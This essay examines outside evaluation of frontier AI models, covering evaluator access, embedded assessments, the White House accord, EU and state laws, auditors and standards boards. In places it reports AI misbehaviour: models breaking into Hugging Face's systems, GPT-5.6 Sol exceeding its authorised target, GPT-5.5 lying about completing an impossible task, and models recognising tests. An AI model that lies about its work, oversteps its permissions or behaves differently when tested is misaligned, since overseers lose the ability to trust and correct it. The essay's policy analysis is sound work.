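Gyges seems right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but he goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would hardly have done. It is harder to tell whether such criticism changes what Anthropic does.

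### How openly people voice the doubts

The suppliers who privately doubted a certificate did not know how many others agreed. Much of the doubt about AI evaluations is already in print. METR criticises the evidence in the reports it reviews. OpenAI publishes a list of ways that evaluations go wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Specialists must know about most of these problems and know that their colleagues do too, so they would learn less from an anonymous survey than the suppliers would.

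People are more careful when they complain about how a particular company treats its evaluators. Axios did not name the testers who told it about shrinking deadlines. Lawrence Chan spoke under his own name, but he no longer works for METR. He said that companies give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Confidential contracts may keep other complaints from becoming public.

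The public probably knows much less than the specialists. A business choosing an AI model might read that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 and be reassured, without learning that METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

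## Whether an AI company can skip or change its evaluators alone

Specialists already criticise AI evaluations in public, so it is unlikely that AI companies keep them because each thinks its doubts are unusual. A company might still keep them because it would be worse off if it were the only one to drop them, as the fittings maker would be if she dropped ISO 9001 alone.

The consequences for an AI company that acts alone depend on what it changes. It could replace a test, hire a different evaluator, or keep the evaluator but change the procedure, which until recently was usually a brief check shortly before release. It could also release a model that no outsider had examined. A company may be free to do some of these and not others. Firms listed on a stock exchange, for instance, can change their auditor but can't go without one.

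### Changing the tests

Developers and test makers replace AI tests quickly because models outgrow them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reported scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar games. That FrontierMath tier was already in its second version, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, also has a refined version.

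Developers also rewrite their own tests without asking anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced harder questions about forbidden content because its models had nearly mastered the old ones. OpenAI also merged two categories of content and renamed a third. It changed its method of forecasting how often a model will misbehave so much that it could no longer fairly check its previous card's forecasts. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. By September it had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

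Unlike the fittings maker, an AI developer can rewrite its evaluation questions between one evaluation and the next, so AI safety evaluations don't meet the first condition for lock-in.

A shared benchmark has a network effect, because buyers can compare models more easily when every developer reports the same one. But a developer can report results from an old test and a new one side by side. Scores on the same benchmark are also often less comparable than they look. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, but OpenAI reported results on only 477 of them. Anthropic averaged its results over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. Outsiders would probably benefit if developers changed their tests less freely.

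Most people in the field would presumably welcome better tests, but agreeing to switch wouldn't create them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. The field is in much the same position as the packaging makers who would gladly have used a laboratory test if one had existed.

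### Changing the evaluators

OpenAI released several major models in 2026, and published sources show some of the evaluators it chose. The *GPT-5.5* system card lists hacking tests by the security company Irregular and by the US and UK government institutes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists work by the UK institute and Apollo. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes further testing by the UK institute, which found misaligned behaviour.

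| Model | Outside evaluators included |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | UK AI Security Institute (hacking, safeguards), US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (hacking), Irregular (hacking), Apollo (deliberate underperformance) |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | UK AI Security Institute (alignment, safeguards, how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning), Apollo (deliberate underperformance) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK AI Security Institute (alignment, monitoring), Apollo (alignment) |
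| GPT-6.2 (November) | UK AI Security Institute (alignment) |

Other bodies may have tested these models too, so a missing name doesn't mean that OpenAI dropped anyone.

OpenAI kept using evaluators who had embarrassed it. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that Apollo caught GPT-5.5 lying about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples. Apollo then tested the next two models in the table, and in November OpenAI agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company. OpenAI may have found the criticism useful, had few good replacements, or expected people to notice if a critic disappeared. Either of the last two reasons would make an evaluator somewhat hard to drop, but the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

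Developers have gone without a leading evaluator before. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. METR then seems to have had no special access for some time, and other evaluators also had little access before release. METR later resumed work with both companies.

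Adding evaluators is also easy. Besides METR, Anthropic now uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's November agreements brought in Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

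Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic therefore seems locked in to a particular evaluator. This evidence covers only those two companies, so Google, Meta and xAI may behave differently.

### Changing the procedure

The brief check before release is a better candidate for lock-in, because many people dislike it and an alternative exists. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may detect that it is being tested. Evaluators who work inside the company for months can examine at least the first two problems directly.

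The old procedure was not locked in. If it had been, no company would have wanted to change it first, but Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising the same. In Farrell and Saloner's terms, Anthropic was eager enough to start and OpenAI was willing to follow.

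Anthropic may not have been the main cause. The summer's incidents had embarrassed the whole industry, and the government was taking an interest, so both companies may have been responding to the same pressure. Similarly, the pandemic gave every college a reason to act on admissions tests at the same time.

OpenAI also followed only part of the way. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. In Farrell and Saloner's model, a follower either changes or stays put, but an AI company can make a smaller change by letting evaluators in and limiting what they can see. A reader who knows only that two companies have "embedded evaluators" may not realise how different the arrangements are.

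Still, the change has some substance. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers. METR chooses what to look for within the agreed access. It could not have done this search by testing the finished model for a few days.

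### When something is missing

The best way to tell whether a company would suffer for excluding outside evaluators entirely would be to see who reacted to releases without outside testing. The clearest recent cases instead involve missing or thin documentation, which is related but weaker evidence.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would rate every new model from one to three in each of four risk areas, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking a California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

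OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older set of rules, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results. But the Midas Project says those rules don't cover loss of control.

OpenAI planned to offer Astra to all its paying subscribers and through Amazon's cloud service despite the missing ratings. Customers may not have known the ratings were missing, since the Midas Project's complaint came out after the launch. Outside evaluators had also examined these models, so nobody had to judge a model that had no outside evaluation.

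Mowshowitz's review *GPT 5.5* suggests that even informed readers don't necessarily reject a model because its documentation is thin. He called GPT-5.5's system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and thought it told readers relatively little. He still recommended the model for web searches and other straightforward requests, and thought it unlikely to pose big new risks.

Some AI models released in 2025 had late or missing documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but didn't publish its model card until April. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Days later the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The department had presumably chosen the companies before Grok 4 came out, but it evidently didn't cancel xAI's contract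 over the missing card.

In all these cases, the objections came mainly from watchdogs, commentators and rival researchers. There is little sign of the penalty that keeps the fittings maker certified. Some customers or investors may still have cared, since these are only a few cases and a customer who quietly chose another model would leave no public trace.

One likely reason is that a developer may have an innocent motive for skipping an outside test, such as saving time. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and outside tests are skipped by half the developers of dangerous models and 30 percent of the developers of safe ones. The chance that an untested model is dangerous is then about 16 percent, not much above the 10 percent for all new models. If only 2 percent of the developers of safe models skipped the tests, that chance would be about 74 percent. Skipping could therefore become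 much more damaging to a developer as outside testing becomes routine, even if the tests don't improve.

An AI company's customers may also have less at stake than buyers of hydraulic fittings, whose machines stop if a fitting bursts. A company that uses an AI model to draft letters loses nothing directly if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital. This is an inference from how other certificates work. Customers who give AI agents access to their own systems have more reason to worry.

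Even if a developer refuses to cooperate, METR and others can test its model once the public can use it, just as U.S. News could rank Yale without its help. But they can't examine models that the company keeps for its own staff or find a danger before release.

The second condition for lock-in is also not met here, since there is no sign that most developers, let alone evaluators or customers, would like everyone to stop using outside evaluators. The companies have been promising more access, though they may be promising more than they want to give, as firms often do under public pressure. Evaluators, however, clearly want deeper checks.

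### When an alarming result is good publicity

A supplier that fails an audit has good reason to hide the result. According to Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, an AI developer may be glad to publish an alarming one. A finding that a model can plan deceptively or help with a cyberattack also shows investors and customers that the model is very capable. Leicht argues that developers encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards.

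OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra fits this argument. In the announcement, OpenAI promotes the model's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, in the same paragraph as the mathematics score. OpenAI had also placed the model in its highest risk category for cyberattacks, so it was advertising the same ability that requires the strictest safeguards.

This gives developers a reason other than lock-in to welcome evaluators. A company that benefits from the publicity isn't locked in, even if it privately thinks the tests are poor. The argument is much weaker for tests of how a model behaves. No company would advertise that its model lied in 29 percent of samples, and in the same announcement OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model.

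Leicht thinks this arrangement hurts evaluators. Politicians may come to see them as part of the companies' publicity, and people get used to alarming findings that never delay a release. If evaluators warn about a model and it then does no obvious harm, sceptics will cite the episode when evaluators next raise an alarm. He argues that evaluators should demand that the company stop if their results show serious danger now, and shouldn't let the press present the results as an emergency if they only show where the technology is heading. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, though someone other than the evaluator could make it.

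METR's recent reviews go some way towards this, because they state whether METR agrees that the risk is low. But disagreeing with a company's argument is different from advising it not to release a model.

### What evaluators can't refuse

An evaluator needs a developer more than the developer needs any one evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI each use several evaluators. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an evaluator that loses access to one of these companies can't study its unreleased models anywhere else.

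Under the terms Transluce published, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar problems. OpenAI approves the individuals Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request during the review. The reviewers will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but can't publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information from the final report.

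Transluce has some protection. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

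Most contracts between AI developers and evaluators are confidential, so an evaluator negotiating its first one may not know what terms others have obtained, and might accept a restriction that another had successfully refused. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could also influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Evaluators can be at a disadvantage even when a developer gives them access in good faith. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes how each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs to know exactly which version of a model it is testing, since a developer could submit one version and sell another, but the developer may not want to reveal this. The evaluator wants to hide its questions so that the developer can't use them in training, but the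 questions usually have to pass through the developer's own computers. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of an earlier ARC-AGI test, and the organisers withheld the fully secret questions. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that existing methods seldom protect the evaluator's privacy.

The plants in Gujarat had power over their auditors because they chose and paid them. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they examine, but they depend on those companies for access. If the comparison holds, refusing payment removes only part of the pressure to be lenient. The evaluators' published criticism suggests that they have so far resisted the pressure that remains.

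Evaluators may be closer to lock-in than the developers they check. Suppose four evaluators each value their present access at 10, much better access at 25 and no access at 0. An evaluator that refuses the present terms alone gets nothing, because the developer carries on with the other three. If all four refuse, each gains 15 if the developer gives in and loses 10 if it doesn't. Refusing together is therefore worthwhile only if they think the developer is more than 40 percent likely to give in.

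No evaluator in this example gains by refusing alone, and all would prefer better terms for everyone. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard on minimum operating conditions, AEF-1, that may offer an alternative, and Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it worked under. But evaluators could insist on such a standard only if developers would rather accept it than release a model with no evaluators. The evidence on missing documentation suggests that developers might not have that preference.

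Evaluators differ in ways the example leaves out. A government institute has other sources of influence, while a small nonprofit may think poor access is much better than none. Evaluators have also won some improvements separately. METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic's redactions affected its findings, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Skilled evaluators are scarce, which should help them bargain with any developer that wants a credible check.

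### Too little commitment

The opposite view is that AI companies are too free to narrow outside evaluations, delay them or let them lapse whenever they become inconvenient.

The events of autumn 2026 support it. Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign its November agreements, and that OpenAI's announcement of them didn't mention the stronger promise Altman made in September. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

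Companies locked into an old standard need help leaving it together, while companies that can leave too easily need a reason to stay. The second description fits the evidence on AI developers better. They have changed tests, evaluators and procedures on their own, and those that published late or incomplete safety documents seem to have faced few consequences. The UK institute and Apollo regularly work on OpenAI's models, and this could become a habit that is harder to break, but OpenAI may also continue the arrangement because it is useful.

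Stronger commitments could create the lock-in that is now missing, especially if companies commit to a particular test. If OpenAI had promised in early 2026 to test every model on ExploitBench, by September it would have been bound to a test on which its new model scored 100 percent. A promise to give evaluators access to internal models and let them publish their findings would probably stay useful for longer.

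## How laws, accords and contracts could create lock-in

A rule can specify a test, an evaluator, a procedure or an outcome. For example, a government that wants new AI models checked for hacking ability could require every developer to run ExploitBench, or to let METR do the testing. It could require only that some qualified outsider test each model with current methods. Or it could forbid developers to release a model that helps people break into hospital computer systems, and leave the checking to the developers.

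Rules that name a test or an evaluator create the strongest lock-in, because a developer can't replace either until somebody amends the rule. A developer that finds a better hacking test may add it, but must keep running the old one even after its models score 100 percent. An evaluator named in a rule can't lose its clients, so it could cut its effort further than Barnett's registrar, whose clients could switch at a price. Insurers and customers also start to rely on the named test or evaluator, and some will object when a legislator tries to change the rule.

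Evaluators can write new questions if only the procedure is required, and they have the most freedom if only an outcome is required. However, it is hard to check in advance whether a developer has achieved an outcome.

A law that requires firms to run a named test can lead to lock-in if the habits that form around the law outlast it. Bond funds, for example, kept using credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to stop mandating them. The legal duty is not lock-in by itself, just as the lift operator's yearly inspection was not.

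### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord.

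webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and to have an internal team make sure that this monitoring works. It must also partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

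The accord therefore specifies a procedure, but no test or particular evaluator. The outside auditor's task is also narrow, since an auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended even if the company designed them to do very little.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked over AI legislation, which Trump opposes. Critics told Rugaber and colleagues that it was vague and relied too much on self-policing. The companies were already taking some of its measures or had promised to.

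The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor's report took another two years.

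The wording also changed between September and December. The accord lets a company "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, while the December White House statement has companies "hire an external auditor". METR takes no fee from the companies it examines and usually calls its work evaluation. Read literally, the December statement would cover an accounting firm but might not cover METR. The White House may not have meant anything by the difference, but a law that copied the later wording could determine for years who does this work.

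The accord is easy to revise, at least for the companies that signed it. They agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and they reached the accord itself quickly. Stan cites reports that the idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support. Excess inertia is less likely in an industry where six company leaders can agree on a text within days than in one with thousands of scattered suppliers. But a one-page text without penalties is easy to agree on, and the companies would probably argue much longer over replacing a test on which one of them had just done well.

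Microsoft and Amazon have stayed out of the accord without any obvious penalty so far. A signatory that withdrew, however, would face questions about what its auditor had found. It would attract less suspicion if four others had already left. The accord could therefore become a true case of lock-in if most signatories came to doubt the audits and had a better alternative.

### Review by the government

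A separate US arrangement does name the evaluator. In May 2026 the government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government can't approve or block a launch under the order.

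A developer can't send its model to METR instead and count that as a government review. This matters little while the review is voluntary. But if federal agencies bought only reviewed models, every developer that wanted to sell to them would depend on one examiner.

The administration can rewrite the review process without Congress, but outsiders may find it hard to suggest improvements. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Companies left out of the briefing would have had to decide whether to join a process they knew little about.

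### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, developers that sign must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to running their own tests.

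The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call, and failed to appoint one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Skilled evaluators are so scarce that some developers may need the second exception, but a developer that didn't look very hard could also use it.

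The code describes a procedure in some detail. It gives examples of methods, such as sets of questions and attempts to break a model's safeguards, but doesn't make any single benchmark compulsory. The Act behind it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office can organise a review of the code without changing the Act. The greater risk of lock-in comes from the harmonised standard that is meant to follow the code, a technical document that European standards bodies produce and the EU formally recognises. Under the Act, developers can rely on the code until that standard exists. A developer who then follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If the standard named a test, a developer could still lawfully use another, but it would have to persuade the Commission that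 its choice was adequate. Most developers would probably run the named test, even if they doubted it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require it to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

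Under California's law, a developer can change evaluators by rewriting its own framework and publishing its reasons. But the law could make it harder to skip outside evaluation altogether, because readers can see when a developer hasn't used an outside evaluator. As more developers report outside evaluations, readers have more reason to suspect that a developer reporting none has something to hide.

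New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Like SB 53, it does not specify a test or evaluator, but the staff of a permanent office may come to prefer the kind of report they are used to. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI laws, so either law could be overridden before such a preference forms.

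### Customers and insurers

Contracts could cause lock-in sooner than these laws, because buyers often demand a standard by name. Many companies already won't buy business software until the supplier shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls over matters such as data security.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the American Institute of CPAs and AIUC, a company that arranges insurance for AI agents. It pairs SOC 2 with a certificate called AIUC-1, which covers AI agents sold to businesses. Evaluators test the agents and retest them every quarter. The certificate doesn't establish whether the underlying model could help with a biological attack or deceive its developer.

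AIUC-1 resembles ISO 9001 more closely than anything METR produces does. Purchasing clerks can ask for it by name, so it could gain the same network effect. Insurers could also give certified firms a discount. Quarterly tests help keep each result current, but they don't make the standard easier to replace.

Suppose a supplier has 300 customers on three-year contracts that all require the same certificate, and a third of the contracts come up for renewal each year. A better certificate then appears, and every customer agrees to ask for it at the next renewal. After one year, 200 contracts still require the old certificate, and after two years 100 do. The supplier has to pay for both certificates until the last of the old contracts expires, even though nobody prefers the old certificate.

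The table compares what each arrangement names and how people can change it.

| Arrangement | What it names | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A procedure: an outsider assesses the company's controls | The signatories agree on new terms |
| Federal review before release | An evaluator: the US government | The administration rewrites the framework |
| EU code of practice | A procedure: qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with exceptions | The AI Office organises a review, or a harmonised standard takes over |
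| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No outside check, only disclosure of how the developer uses one | The developer revises its framework, or legislators amend the law |
| A contract that requires AIUC-1 | A particular certificate | The customer and supplier amend the contract |

The laws and the accord let developers choose their tests, but the people who fill in the details over the next year or two could easily limit that choice.

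### The argument over auditors

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm reviewing controls that it helped the developer design. She also warns that an auditor may agree to leave major risks out of a review, and that customers may then read the narrow report as approval of the whole system.

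Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules in his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Schellman and A-LIGN both sell audits, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman provides the accredited AI assurance she discusses. Rules about qualifications would probably create more work for such firms. If the rules relied on credentials from accounting or cybersecurity, they could also keep out a small research group that knows far more about how models deceive their testers. Desai partly anticipates this problem, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something useful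 and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

Their complaint is still sound, because a developer that can pick any auditor, set the scope and call the result independent can shop for a lenient one, as drivers seem to do with emissions tests. The six companies had only four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor, so several will presumably choose one before anyone has agreed on what an auditor must be able to do.

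### The price of an early standard

A common standard would make developers easier to compare and make it harder for them to shop for a lenient auditor. It could also lock in a poor method before anyone knows how to do better.

Suppose developers' models have twelve serious faults a year, two at careful companies and ten at careless ones. Without a common standard, the careful companies choose audits that catch 80 percent of faults, and the careless ones choose audits that catch 20 percent. Together, these audits catch 3.6 faults a year. If a mediocre common standard required audits that catch 60 percent of faults at every company, they would catch 7.2, twice as many, although the careful companies would get worse audits than before.

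Now suppose the standard stays the same while models change, so that each year it catches 15 percentage points fewer of the faults. The audits that companies choose for themselves keep up with the models. The standard finds 5.4 faults after one year, 3.6 after two (the same as the free market) and 1.8 after three. In this example, a weak standard is well worth having if someone revises it every year, but harmful if revision takes five and a half years. That much time passed between the SEC's March 2011 proposal to remove ratings from its money-fund rule and the date when funds had to comply.

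The example favors the free market, since careless companies' auditors might not keep up either. It also assumes that developers buy only the required audit. A careful company could also pay for a better one, though its managers may find the expense hard to defend once an official standard exists.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) raise a more basic objection than timing. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, they argue that politicians and companies talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards like ISO's. Such standards are technical, rest on consensus and get their authority from experts in the subject and usually from a recognised body. An evaluation may be technical but lack the other two features. The person who chooses its tasks and scoring method may work for the company that sells the model.

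Abdu and Jacobs think this confusion shifts power. If legislators accept a benchmark for "fairness" as a standard, they let AI researchers decide a question that belongs to civil-rights lawyers and the public. The benchmark looks neutral, so few people ask who chose it. Abdu and Jacobs also point out that people interpret benchmark scores loosely. GPT-4 made headlines for passing the bar exam, although passing an exam is quite different from practising law.

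Their critique is a good reason not to write today's benchmarks into law. It applies less to METR's reviews, which set out an argument and its weaknesses instead of reducing a model to a score. Consensus doesn't guarantee quality either, because ISO 9001 went through the kind of process they describe and many certified firms still doubt it.

### Keeping the standard replaceable

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire because developers often change their systems after an evaluation. That is sensible, but by their estimate, four audits a year at the lowest assurance level would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a small developer, and there may not be enough evaluators to do the work.

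Setting an expiry date on findings also keeps results current without changing the test that produces them. The fittings maker's certificate expires every three years, and she renews it under the same standard each time. To make a test replaceable, a rule would have to let the test itself expire unless someone showed that it still separated safe models from dangerous ones. But the deadline could pass before a replacement was ready, leaving developers with no test.

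Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and having a separate body oversee them. An overseer could repeat some of an auditor's tests, punish bad work and tell buyers which auditors to trust. This would answer most of the complaints from Schellman and A-LIGN, and it might help a good new evaluator with no record yet. But whoever writes the entry requirements is likely to base them on how existing auditors work, which would keep out evaluators with a different method. Accreditation can also fail to catch poor work. ISO 9001 has an international system for accrediting registrars, yet quality managers in China still described audits done without a factory visit.

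One proposal is to take control of the auditor's fee away from the company being audited. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns auditors to them. The best evidence comes from the trial in Gujarat, where central payment was one of several changes that together made auditors report much more honestly.

In AI, however, payment may be a smaller problem than access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but still depends on it for access. A fund would need the power to secure access for its auditors, and a voluntary accord can't provide that. The fund's managers would also decide which evaluators get work. If they sent every developer to the same evaluator, they would create the dependence on a single evaluator that a replaceable standard is meant to avoid.

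In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue that publishing more audit standards can do harm, because it produces inconsistent documents that nobody follows and that soon go out of date. They want a standing board to keep developing and updating audit methods, and they draw on fields such as aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting. A law could then require developers to follow the board's current methods without naming any particular test.

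A board is the most direct answer to excess inertia. When it replaced a test, every developer would switch on the same date, so none would have to go first. The board would help most if contracts with customers and insurers also referred to its current methods. Otherwise developers would have to keep running the old test to meet those contracts.

The companies could capture the board. The accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly and write standards together, and the accord gives outsiders no seat. A board of the six companies could change a test quickly, but it might also drop one because their models kept failing it. Adding evaluators, independent scientists and representatives of the public would make that harder but would probably slow the board down. Some legislators will also dislike giving a private body the power to change what the law requires.

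Even a fast, honest board can choose only among existing methods. If evaluators still can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, the board would have to say in its standard that the question is unresolved.
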